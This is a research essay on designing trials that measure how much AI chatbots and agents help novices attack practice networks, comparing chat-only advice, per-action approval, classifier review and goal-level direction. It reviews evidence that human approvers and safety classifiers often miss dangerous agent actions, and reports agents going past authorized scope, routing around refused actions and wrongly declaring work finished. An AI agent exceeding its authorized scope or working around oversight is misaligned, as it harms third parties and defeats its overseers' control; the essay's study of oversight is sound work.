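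The main measure was score per minute. With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98 percent and was no longer significantly different from the experts'. The experts' rate hardly changed. They recognized standard algorithms up to 2.4 times faster with AI but spent more time on some of the custom code. AI also occasionally misled both novices and experts. Three participants reported a nonexistent security flaw that the AI had suggested, and spent far longer than average on the code in question.

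EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, makes this problem sound bigger in a summary that says AI suggestions led participants to pursue false hypotheses in about 20 percent of sessions. In the paper, 20 percent is the share of explanations that contained any misunderstanding, and half of those explanations came from people working without AI.

The experiment resembles a chat-only condition in that the AI could neither run the program nor reach a target. But participants used the chat box for only 75 of their 1,517 requests. They mostly right-clicked on a piece of code and chose a feature such as "summarize", which sent a prompt that the researchers had written in advance, so the novices had little need to write their own. Some features also directly renamed parts of the code on the screen. The novices had two years of reverse engineering experience on average, so they were not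 beginners. The models, such as GPT-4o, were older than most of those in the RAND trial.

These differences may explain why novices did so well here while RAND's participants barely finished the harder chains. Advice helps most when someone lacks knowledge but can use it once she has it. An expert already knows much of what the AI tells her, and a complete beginner may not be able to act on it. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, 85 percent of people who reported neither security nor AI expertise solved at most one challenge, while 64 percent of those with little security expertise but plenty of AI expertise reached middling or high scores. The benefit of chat advice may therefore peak somewhere above the beginner level, though no trial has established where.

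The pattern may not carry over to agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes results from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. Among teams with agents, experienced teams had large gains and inexperienced ones had weaker results. The teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so the difference may reflect which teams chose to use them.

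### A live competition

Tang and colleagues observed a competition that shows in more detail how people use a hacking chatbot. Researchers from IBM and William & Mary, an American university, ran the event on campus with newly written challenges. Of its 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, and each watched a two-minute video about the assistant. The assistant offered three Claude models and, unlike a plain chatbot, could call some tools and search a library of documents about such competitions. But participants ran the commands on their own machines and submitted the flags themselves.

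Thirty-eight participants used the assistant, producing 2,299 messages in 168 chats. Before the event, 80 percent had expected to work with it by trial and error, and 61 percent had expected to refine solutions together. In practice, delegation was the most common pattern, with a prevalence of 38 percent, compared with an average of 16 percent for refining solutions, asking for confirmation and rejecting suggestions. To delegate, people typically pasted in the whole challenge and added something like "solve this".

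Lower-scoring teams delegated more as the hours passed, going from specific questions about a command to vague ones about what to try next. Higher-scoring teams often began by handing over whole challenges and later broke the work into smaller parts. The researchers think these teams may have been collecting the easy points first and saving their own effort for the challenges the AI couldn't solve.

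Prompts were often poor. The researchers graded 1,430 and rated 537 low in quality and only 329 high. On tasks with a known outcome, people with more AI experience succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people with less. One person coded all the chats. A second pass three weeks later gave similar results, which shows that the coding was consistent but not that it was accurate.

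For the autonomous runs, Tang and colleagues paired four agents with the same three models. The combination that would have taken second place, a proprietary agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model use. With the weakest of the three models, the same agent scored 1,100 points.

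The comparison shows that these models could solve many challenges that most of the people with access to them failed to solve. It doesn't isolate the effect of removing the person from the chat, because it wasn't randomized and the agents had other advantages. They had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the best ones could install tools and run commands directly, which the assistant could not do on a participant's machine. The ranking also included teams whose members weren't in the study.

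### The person as relay

Before the competition, most participants said they preferred to understand the AI's commands and code before running them. Judging by the chat logs, they seldom tried. After the assistant suggested a command or some code, participants took a median of 23 seconds to send back the output. That included the time to read the suggestion, copy it, run it, wait for the result and paste it into the chat. When the assistant proposed a next step and the participant simply agreed, the median was 14 seconds. Participants reviewed and rejected fewer than 1 percent of suggested commands. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the chats, concluded that users were essentially acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

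Participants probably thought more than the logs show. The logs contain only what participants told the assistant, so someone who ignored a bad command without saying so would not count as rejecting it. The median of 23 seconds also covers only replies that included the output, but it still leaves little time for judgment.

In one sense this is no longer advice, because the AI chose the next step and the participant carried it out almost automatically. In the chat-only condition, the operator is supposed to plan each step using the AI's advice. A participant who only relays is instead doing the harness's job of running commands and returning results, so the arrangement resembles an agent whose operator approves everything.

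A trial should nevertheless count her as working under chat-only advice, because researchers assign people to a set-up, not to a way of using it. The AI can do nothing to the target unless she acts, and she can stop relaying whenever she likes. If researchers moved the relayers into another category afterward, they would be comparing self-selected groups, which might differ in skill or tiredness. The trial should measure relaying as a behavior within the condition, since it is one of the things people do with a chatbot when they have a deadline.

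If people relaying commands for an AI do much worse than an agent with the same model, the time spent relaying is unlikely to be the main reason. Relaying a chain of 200 commands at 23 seconds each takes about 77 minutes, which fits easily into eight hours even after adding the time the AI needs to answer. More probably, relayers paste only part of an output, leave out something they didn't know was important, or give up, whereas a harness can return the output of each command without fail.

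A person can add something that a harness would not. One high-scoring team gave the assistant a useful clue by telling it that the server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. But many participants added nothing. The researchers counted 407 messages that contained a command's output with little or no explanation.

Three figures would let readers judge how much advice a chat-only condition involved: the share of suggested commands that participants ran unchanged, the median time before they reported the result, and the share of next steps that the AI proposed. Two trials could meet the definition of chat-only advice yet differ greatly on all three. Calculating the first figure requires logs of both the participant's commands and the chat.

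### What a chat-only trial measures

If people mostly paste challenges in and results back, chat-only trials arguably measure prompting and relaying more than they measure AI. We could then learn little about the model from a low result. Zhang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. In their study, novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions as novices with only the internet, yet the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. The poor prompts in the competition and a newer agent's later success on RAND's challenges also support this view.

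However, the biology comparison is easier for the models than a hacking trial would be. A model can answer an exam question by itself, but to attack a network without a person it needs a harness, which also gives it more abilities.

Chatbots also give bad advice, and better prompting may not fix this. Hong and colleagues found that models frequently produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In their trial, neither previous experience with language models nor heavier use of them made a statistically significant difference to success at growing cells. Basque and colleagues also found no link between experience with AI and performance, but their participants mostly used ready-made prompts and so had little chance to show any skill. The competition results suggest otherwise, perhaps because competitors had to write their own prompts for open-ended problems.

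A trial could partly settle this by giving a random half of its chat-only participants tested prompts and a short guide to reporting results to the model. If that half did much better than the rest, prompting and relaying were holding people back. If it did no better, the limit was probably the model's advice or people's ability to use it.

The usual reply to the whole argument is that real chatbot users also prompt badly. A person who doesn't know what to ask achieves less, and a measure of uplift should reflect that. One competitor with no security experience, who still solved several challenges, told the researchers that the greatest limitation had been not knowing what questions to ask. A would-be attacker with no training has the same difficulty, so correcting for it would produce a figure that describes no real user.

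This reply is right, but it justifies the result only for chatbot users who resemble the participants. A participant who has had a two-minute video or a four-hour course poorly represents someone who has spent months learning what a particular model does well and how to word requests so that it doesn't refuse. The reply also doesn't apply to people who can install an agent, because they no longer have to carry commands and results back and forth. A chat-only trial estimates what a chatbot adds for people with a given amount of practice, not the most that the same model could help them do in another set-up.

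## Agents that need approval for each action

Under per-action approval, the operator must approve each action the agent proposes before it runs. She can also refuse the action or, in some harnesses, edit it before approving it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products and found that 15 could stop for approval. The products differ in how much one approval covers, what triggers a request, which answers the person can give and how much she sees before answering, so readers learn very little about the supervision from the words "with approval" in a protocol.

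Trials should limit how operators can edit an agent's proposed actions, because an operator who can rewrite any proposal can replace every one with her own command, which amounts to taking over one action at a time. A trial that bars takeover to isolate the effect of approval should also bar edits.

What the agent does after a refusal also varies. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains that a user can attach a comment to a refusal, and the agent then continues, taking the comment as the reason for the refusal. Without a comment, the agent usually stops until the user writes again. The protocol should specify which of these happens, since a novice who has to restart the agent after each refusal will soon learn not to refuse.

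### What one approval covers

Letting the agent bundle fifty commands into one script reduces the number of decisions the operator makes, but it also requires her to approve commands before anyone has seen the results they depend on. When she approves commands one at a time, she sees each result before deciding on the next.

The person approving each action may not see the code being run, because an agent can write a script to a file and then ask to run the file by name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a request to run a setup program. The request is one short line and looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. In 31 of the reports, a prompt that showed a command without its effects contributed to the problem.

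What counts as one action can vary even within one product. When Claude Code compares a chain of commands with a user's saved rules, it splits the chain and requires permission for each part. The classifier that can approve actions in the user's place treats the whole chain as one action, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In another setting, the agent writes a program that uses many tools, and the classifier reviews the program once before it runs. A log of "actions approved" could therefore count the same fifty operations as fifty actions or as one.

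When an operator approves actions one at a time, a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to something the operator never wanted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw records into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only someone who remembers the earlier step can see the problem. On a practice network, an operator might likewise approve forty sensible actions without noticing that the agent has drifted from the objective. The approval screen should therefore show recent actions as well as the pending one.

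### Exemptions and shortcuts

Agents sold as asking for approval take many actions without it. Claude Code doesn't ask in any mode before running a built-in set of read-only commands, which list or display things without changing them. By default, OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks when it needs to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which only 720 would have needed a person's approval.

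Users can further reduce the number of approval prompts with allow-lists, rules that approve certain commands in advance. They can write these rules themselves or create them by choosing "don't ask again" when a prompt appears. In Claude Code, that choice lasts until the session ends for file edits, but for commands it applies to every later session in the same project.

Many such rules allow nearly any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning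 with "python".

A novice in a trial can thus end per-action approval with one click. If she chooses "don't ask again" for Python in the first 15 minutes, the agent will, for most purposes, stop asking for her approval. Researchers would still count her under per-action approval, and her log would show few approvals and no refusals, which could be mistaken for evidence that the agent behaved well.

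### The cost in time

If an attack needs *n* approvals and each takes *s* seconds, approval delays the agent by *n* × *s* seconds. In a hypothetical eight-hour session, 300 approvals at 10 seconds each would delay it by 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes.

Ten seconds is a realistic pace for someone who isn't reading closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people approve 18 everyday actions, such as booking a ride. All 18 took them 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds each. Careful review takes much longer. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked each to judge 12 proposals, half of them bad. The last column below applies their median times to the 300 hypothetical approvals.

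| What the screen showed | Bad proposals approved | Median time per decision | Time for 300 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| The same facts, reorganized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds | 2 hours 46 minutes |

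People with more information approved fewer bad proposals but took about twice as long. The difference between the two fullest screens is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 20 points fewer bad approvals with the reorganized screen to 4 points more. In a trial, participants could spend over an hour more of the session reading instead of attacking, depending on which screen they use.

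If approvals add 50 minutes to an eight-hour attempt and change nothing else, the only runs they cause to fail are those that would have finished in the last 50 minutes. An agent that would have completed the attack chain in five hours still completes it in under six. A trial that records only whether each attempt succeeded within eight hours may therefore miss the delay, so researchers should also record when each attempt succeeded. Approval also adds idle time, because the agent waits whenever its operator is away, for example at lunch, while under goal-level direction it would have kept working.

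### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic has published the largest set of figures on how users handle approval requests, all from coding. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. In 25 percent of interactive sessions, permission checks are bypassed from the start, so hardly any requests appear.

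The 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show that users are inattentive. If 97 of every 100 proposals are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 97 of them. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but a user who wants changes to a plan would normally choose the option to keep planning and explain what to change. Some of the 39 percent are therefore probably requests for revision, which have no close equivalent when the agent asks to run a test.

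Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it tested people on a proposal they should have refused. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

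Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command they were asked to approve. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the classifier stopped alone.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when each tester would see the command. If the timing was not random, some of the drop may have come from testers who approve prompts quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and probably read less throughout.

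Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the results in the announcement that made automated approval the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, because they worked in an environment built for the study.

They were also doing a different job from an attacker. Someone guarding a coding environment has to notice commands that would do damage, while an attacker steering an intrusion has to notice proposals that would waste hours, reveal her presence or cut off her access. The attacker has more reason to read each proposal, since the failure would be hers, but a novice may not recognize a bad one. The figure of 13.6 percent could therefore be too low or too high for a hacking trial.

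People were more attentive in other studies. In Yan's experiment, the 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance nobody had asked for. A second group, for whom a model had already screened out some of the safe actions, blocked 53.9 percent. People using the most basic interface that Hossain and colleagues tested refused 45 percent of bad proposals. But both studies were short, and bad proposals were common, making up 7 of 18 in one and half in the other. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad proposal among possibly dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to an eight-hour session with a competent agent.

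*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had grown less careful over time. Yet 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is true, they skim most requests and read only a few closely. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are, but selective reading would also be consistent with a very high approval rate.

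### The argument that approval is goal-level direction in disguise

If people approve by habit, one could argue that a trial has no use for this condition:

1. An attack takes hundreds of actions, so its operator faces hundreds of requests.
2. People who face hundreds of similar requests stop reading and approve nearly all of them.
3. An agent whose operator approves nearly everything does what it would have done without asking.
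4. An agent that does what it would have done without asking gets the same results as one under goal-level direction.

On this view, a trial that includes both conditions pays twice to measure one thing.

Agents often request approval as many times as the argument assumes. Some of the users in the file reports had turned approval off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approving each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. In a trial, though, researchers can set the number of requests by choosing what counts as one action and which actions are exempt.

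Anthropic's experiment provides good evidence that people approve requests out of habit, and Yan's provides rather weaker evidence. Reducing the number of requests may not solve the problem. Yan had a third group write standing rules in advance, and these participants then faced about 11 requests instead of 18. They approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40 percent among people who reviewed every request by hand. The comparison is loose because each group's requests covered a somewhat different mix of actions, but it provides no evidence that people become stricter when they receive fewer requests.

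The argument is weakest where it infers that operators who approve nearly every action have no effect on the outcome. An operator who refuses one proposal in 300 approves 99.7 percent of them, but that one refusal may decide whether the attack succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that in half of all runs the agent proposes one action that would ruin the attempt. Approval could save up to 30 runs in every 100 if operators caught that action as often as Yan's participants blocked overreach, but only about 7 if they caught it as often as Anthropic's testers did. Both cases could have nearly the same approval rate.

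Refusing good proposals can also hinder an attack. Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers using the screen that showed the least detail refused harmless proposals in 10 of 120 decisions. At that rate, a novice would wrongly refuse 25 of 300 good proposals. A participant on a practice network would probably refuse fewer, because the volunteers had reason to be suspicious when half of the proposals they saw were bad. Even so, an attack could go worse with approval than if the agent ran without it.

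Requiring approval also slows the agent, even when the supervisor approves every action without reading it. Results can therefore differ between the conditions with and without approval, even if the agent would take the same actions in both. An intrusion that takes an hour longer gives defenders another hour to notice it.

Keeping the person informed is a less convincing reason to require approval, though a common one. Hossain and colleagues found that people with the short description answered 57 percent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 77 percent for people with the full log. The extra information helped them, and an operator under goal-level direction can have the same log. Approval adds the requirement that she be at the keyboard. That may help her notice an agent repeating the same steps without progress, but she can also click "yes" every ten seconds and take in almost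 nothing.

Delay and rare refusals can both change the outcome, so the argument does not justify dropping the condition. If the argument is right, success rates under the two conditions will be close when operators are inattentive and the deadline is generous. Only a trial that includes both conditions can test this prediction.

### When a classifier approves

A classifier here is a second AI model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic began making it the default on some plans in August 2026, and its documentation now lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Codex offers a similar reviewer, but OpenAI's documentation still lists a person as the default. If a research team uses Claude Code with its default settings and writes "approval required" in its protocol, it will therefore run a different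 condition from the one it describes.

Automated approval became popular because the alternatives are unattractive. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and a model reviewer they have little control over. The reviewers interrupt users far less. In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, and the agent found another way in 4 of the 7 cases it refused. In that snapshot, 3 actions in 10,000 ended with a question to the user.

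How well classifiers protect users is disputed. In Anthropic's test of an earlier version, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate, largely because the classifier did not monitor file edits.

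The bigger problem for a hacking trial is that the classifier judges whether an action is dangerous or exceeds what the user asked for, not whether it will advance an attack. By default it blocks many actions that reach outside the user's own systems or use access the user never granted, and an intrusion consists largely of such actions. The classifier would therefore work more like a chatbot's refusals than like an operator's approval. A team could use the settings to describe the practice network as permitted, but then the trial would no longer test the product as sold.

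When a classifier approves each action instead of the operator, the arrangement is goal-level direction with a safety filter added, so it does not need its own supervision level. Researchers comparing supervision levels should turn the classifier off in every agent condition and say so in the published record. If they want to estimate what a novice gets from the tool with its default settings, they can leave the classifier on for a random half of the goal-level group and report results for both halves.

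If they leave it on, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. A participant may therefore switch from goal-level direction to per-action approval partway through an attack, most likely at a hard step. The log should record each switch.

### When the operator approves a plan

Plan approval is a better candidate for a separate condition. The agent investigates, writes a plan, and waits for the user to approve it. In Claude Code, a user who accepts a plan also chooses the supervision level for carrying it out. The agent can either proceed while the classifier reviews its actions or ask the user about each edit.

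*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, treats planning with an agent and monitoring it in real time as separate forms of oversight. The two require different knowledge. A novice who can't judge a command may well notice that a plan skips a step or targets the wrong machine. If people give plans more thought, as the 39 percent rejection rate may indicate, a few plan approvals could affect an attack more than hundreds of action approvals, with much less delay.

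A single plan at the start would soon be out of date, because the agent doesn't know what it will find on the network. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) gives some reason to spread the checks out. In an experiment with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, checks at chosen points during the task cut completion time by about 14 percent compared with one check at the end. A trial with a five-step attack chain could require approval of a plan before each step, which would mean five decisions instead of 300.

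Plan approval deserves its own condition only if it is compulsory. Under goal-level direction, an operator can already choose to ask for a plan and reject it. Compulsory approval changes who must consent and when, which no other condition covers. The Singapore Consensus recommends human decisions at defined points in place of approval for every action, so governments and companies may soon want to know how such a rule affects results. A team that can add one more group of participants would learn more from compulsory plan approval than from a classifier.

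### Making approval meaningful in a trial

The published record for the novice trial could read like the example below. This version bars takeover so that it can be compared with a goal-level condition that also bars takeover.

| Entry | Per-action approval |
|---|---|
| Model version | The same model and settings as in the other conditions |
| Harness version | Command and file tools; classifier off; the same safety filters as elsewhere |
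| Permission settings | Every action waits for consent, except reading files on the participant's own machine; "don't ask again", auto mode and bypass disabled |
| Starting prompt | The task description used in every condition, plus an instruction to propose one action at a time |
| Operator instructions and training | Four hours, including practice in refusing proposals |
| What counts as one action | One command, or one script of at most 20 lines that the screen shows in full |
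| Allowed inputs | Messages, approvals and refusals with or without a comment; no edits and no takeover |
| Time and cost limits | Eight hours, and the same cap on paid model use as elsewhere |
| Stopping rule | The agent completes the last step or time runs out |

The harness has to enforce the limit on what counts as one action, because an instruction in the prompt only influences what the agent tries. It should reject chained commands and overlong scripts before they reach the operator, and block any file from running if she hasn't seen its contents. The agent can read without approval only on the operator's own machine. It needs her approval to look around the target, because doing so takes time and might alert a defender, even if it changes nothing there.

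Disabling the shortcuts makes the condition less like ordinary use, in which a quarter of sessions begin with the checks off, but it lets the trial measure the effect of approval rather than participants' decisions to give it up. Claude Code has settings that block both auto mode and bypass, and rules that force a prompt even for commands it would normally run without approval. "Don't ask again" needs to be handled separately because a rule saved in one session can carry over to the next participant on the same machine.

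None of this makes participants read the requests. To check whether they do, researchers can plant flawed proposals, as Anthropic did. The flaw should be obvious to anyone who completed the training and reads the request. For example, the proposed action could target a machine that the instructions declared off limits, or delete the participant's own notes. A subtle technical error would test hacking skill instead of attention. The harness changes only the text on the screen. If the participant approves the flawed proposal, the agent's original action runs instead, and if she refuses, the original appears as the next request. Either way, the check delays the attack by only a few seconds.

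One planted flawed proposal per person is enough to estimate a group's average detection rate but gives little information about any individual. An operator who catches 60 percent of flawed proposals will miss a single one 40 percent of the time. With six planted proposals, that operator has a 0.4 percent chance of missing them all, while an operator who catches 14 percent has about a 40 percent chance. Researchers can then describe how attentive their operators were, but dropping the inattentive ones from the main comparison would undo the random assignment. The six proposals should appear at random points throughout the session so that a decline in attention over time isn't confused with a difference between people.

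People who keep finding flaws start looking for them, so planting too many bad proposals would distort the measurement. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying how often bad proposals appear. A trial can do this easily by giving a random half of the group two planted proposals and the other half six. If the second half also refuses more of the agent's genuine proposals, the planted ones are changing the behavior they were meant to measure.

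## Goal-level direction with human takeover

Under goal-level direction, the agent pursues the operator's objective without waiting for her consent, and she may step in at any time. When Yu and colleagues surveyed people with penetration testing experience, 60 of the 159 who used AI said they mainly set the goal, scope and constraints and left the agent to plan and carry out the steps. Of those 60, 46 still had to step in at times. In their trial, all 20 participants with AI began by handing the agent the whole task.

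### Four ways to step in

An operator can affect a running agent in four ways:

- She can redirect it by sending a new instruction, such as to try another machine.
- She can interrupt it, with or without saying why.
- She can answer a question that the agent has stopped to ask.
- She can take over and do steps by hand, then end the run or hand control back.

Directing an agent and taking over from it require different skills. Someone who has never attacked a network can still choose between two options the agent offers, or notice that nothing has happened for 20 minutes. But to take over, she has to continue the attack herself, and she may have needed the agent because she couldn't do that.

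In practice the categories overlap. About 54 percent of the inputs that Yu and colleagues recorded came when the agent had paused for a response, and more than half of those were instructions about what to do next, so many answers were also redirections. A log should therefore record who began the exchange separately from what the operator wanted. It should also record the commands the operator enters by hand. Yu and colleagues used six labels for the purpose of an input, but none covers takeover, so their counts don't show how often people did steps themselves.

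A trial also needs a rule for handing control back, because the agent has no record of what its operator changed while it was stopped. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that required teams mixing human and agent work to mark each hand-off and submit logs from both sides. A trial can automate this by having the harness add the operator's commands and their results to the agent's record before the agent resumes.

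### The operator is part of the treatment

This is the hardest of the four conditions to standardize. Researchers can give everyone the same agent and the same right to step in, but each participant decides when to do so. Over eight hours, participants in Yu and colleagues' trial sent between 8 and 182 inputs, with a median of 44.

Participants who sent more inputs tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This doesn't mean that extra inputs raise scores, since an attack that is going well creates more decisions to make, and keen participants may both write more and do better. One person scored 12 points with 14 inputs, another 126 with 27, and a third 135 with 83. After about two-thirds of all inputs, the agent continued on its existing path.

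Other data show the opposite pattern. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is probably because a better agent needs less help. The number of human inputs both affects the agent's performance and depends on it, so it can't be used as a measure of dose.

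The model also influences the operator's behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. If a team switches to a model that asks fewer questions, participants will send fewer inputs even though their instructions haven't changed. The protocol should specify whether the agent may ask questions and what it does if nobody answers.

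Researchers should hold constant what the operator is allowed to do, what she sees and how she is trained, and treat her actions during the trial as part of the result.

### Three takeover rules

Researchers can reduce this variation by restricting when people may step in. The table compares three rules, which can apply to takeover alone or to every operator input.

| Rule | When the participant may step in | What the trial estimates | What it gives up |
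|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Whenever she likes | The effect of giving such people an agent to use as they see fit | Repeatability, since results depend heavily on who takes part |
| Triggered | After a set time without progress, or when the agent asks | The effect of help when the agent is stuck | Early corrections, and the operator's own judgment of when to act |
| Rationed | Until she has used a fixed number of inputs | The effect of a limited amount of help | Realism, since people save inputs they would otherwise use |

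Letting participants decide when to take over is the closest to what a person at home could do, and it suits a trial of uplift. But a disappointing result could have many explanations, such as participants stepping in too late, too often or not at all.

A triggered rule needs a definition of stalled progress that software can check, such as "no new step of the attack chain for 30 minutes". Elapsed time alone is not enough, because a working agent can be slow. But telling a novice that the agent has stalled gives her information she might not have had, which could help her more than the takeover itself. The software should therefore unlock her controls without giving a reason, although she will soon guess it.

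Letting participants intervene only when the agent asks for help has a different flaw, because the agent can be wrong about whether it needs help. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the agent told one participant that it had exhausted the possible routes. The participant asked it to look further, and it went on to reach the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. If participants could intervene only after a question from the agent, neither could have responded when it confidently said the work was over.

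The reasons people interrupt agents during ordinary coding suggest what a triggered takeover rule would miss. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a timer might catch. In 32 percent, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and there is no reason to expect those moments to coincide with a stall.

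If inputs are rationed, researchers can randomly assign participants 0, 5 or 20 inputs and measure how much each allowance helps. A ration of 5 would be severe, given that the median participant in Yu and colleagues' trial used 44. People would pack several instructions into one message, so each message needs a length limit. A takeover needs a time limit, because otherwise one input could last for hours. Answers to the agent's questions should not count against the ration, or an agent that asks trivial questions will use it up.

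Together, the rules can separate two things a person might contribute. Writing *p*(free), *p*(trig) and *p*(0) for the success rates with free inputs, triggered inputs and none,

*p*(free) − *p*(0) = [*p*(trig) − *p*(0)] + [*p*(free) − *p*(trig)]

The first bracket is the value of help when the agent is stuck, and the second is the value of everything else people do when nobody restricts them. If the rates are 40, 37 and 30 percent, rescue adds 7 points and the rest adds 3. The second bracket could also be negative, if people interrupt an agent that was doing well. Reliably detecting a 3-point difference at these rates would take over 4,000 people in each group. Most teams should use the free rule for their main comparison and the others for measures that vary less from person to person, such as the time lost in each stall.

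### How detailed is the goal?

"Get into this network" and "test this login page" are both goals, but whoever sets the second has already decided where to look. How specific the goal is should therefore be treated as a separate setting, since it can differ between two trials with identical takeover rules.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compared the two kinds of goal directly. The security companies built ten practice websites, each with one weakness modeled on a real incident, and tested agents running three models from mid-to-late 2025. The agents solved nine of the ten challenges when given one site at a time. The companies then asked them to find weaknesses anywhere in the domain that hosted all the sites. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site testing superficial problems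 and seldom pursued a promising lead, whereas a human tester narrowed the search after noticing something interesting.

Cost per success is the cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed:

*C* = *c* / *p*

If a run costs about $2 and agents solve a challenge 40 percent of the time, each success costs about $5 on average. The cost per success (*C*) doubles if runs succeed half as often or if each run costs twice as much, so a trial should report the cost per run (*c*) and the success rate (*p*) separately. Even in the broad version, a success cost no more than about $10. The loss of efficiency matters less to someone who can afford many attempts than to a participant with eight hours.

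A narrow goal helps partly because it reveals that the target has a weakness. An agent assigned to one of the practice sites has this information, but someone choosing among real targets usually doesn't. A trial that names the vulnerable machine therefore removes some of the attacker's work in every condition.

A narrow goal can also keep an agent searching in the wrong place. Wiz Research and Irregular used an agent to investigate how an intruder had entered a real company's system. The starting prompt gave it three locations from an earlier search, and the agent spent about an hour and 500 actions on them without finding anything. A human investigator then searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes, though the investigator had the advantage of having watched the agent fail.

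The operator's contribution may also depend on how specific the goal is. Suppose that with a broad goal, 30 percent of unsupervised runs succeed and 40 percent of people succeed under goal-level direction, but that with a narrow goal that names a starting point, both figures are 70 percent. The operator would then contribute only by deciding where to look, and researchers who tested only the narrow goal would conclude that she contributed nothing. Teams that have the resources should test both goals under both supervision levels.

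The goal should also say what is off limits, but wording alone will not keep an agent inside the boundary. In Yu and colleagues' trial, 15 of the 20 people with AI tested something outside the authorized scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. In one case, the agent suggested an unauthorized network, the participant selected it, and the agent treated the choice as permission. It continued even after recognizing that the network was not on the original list. The same network controls should therefore enforce the boundary in every condition.

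With a free takeover rule, the record for the novice trial could read as follows.

| Entry | Goal-level direction |
|---|---|
| Model version | The same model and settings as in the other conditions |
| Harness version | Command and file tools; classifier off; the same safety filters as elsewhere; a live log of every action and result |
| Permission settings | The agent needs no consent on the practice network; network controls block everything outside it |
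| Starting prompt | The task description used in every condition, plus an instruction to continue if a question goes unanswered for five minutes |
| Operator instructions and training | Four hours, including practice in interrupting, taking over and handing back |
| What counts as one action | The same definition and size limit as in the other conditions |
| Allowed inputs | Any number of messages, interruptions and takeovers; the harness adds manual steps to the agent's record |
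| Time and cost limits | Eight hours, and the same cap on paid model use as elsewhere |
| Stopping rule | The agent or participant completes the last step, or time runs out |

The researchers write the first prompt so that every attempt starts from the same goal, which the participant may then change. If participants wrote this prompt, any who wrote a better one than that used in unsupervised runs would make supervision look more valuable than it is.

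### How people direct agents in ordinary coding

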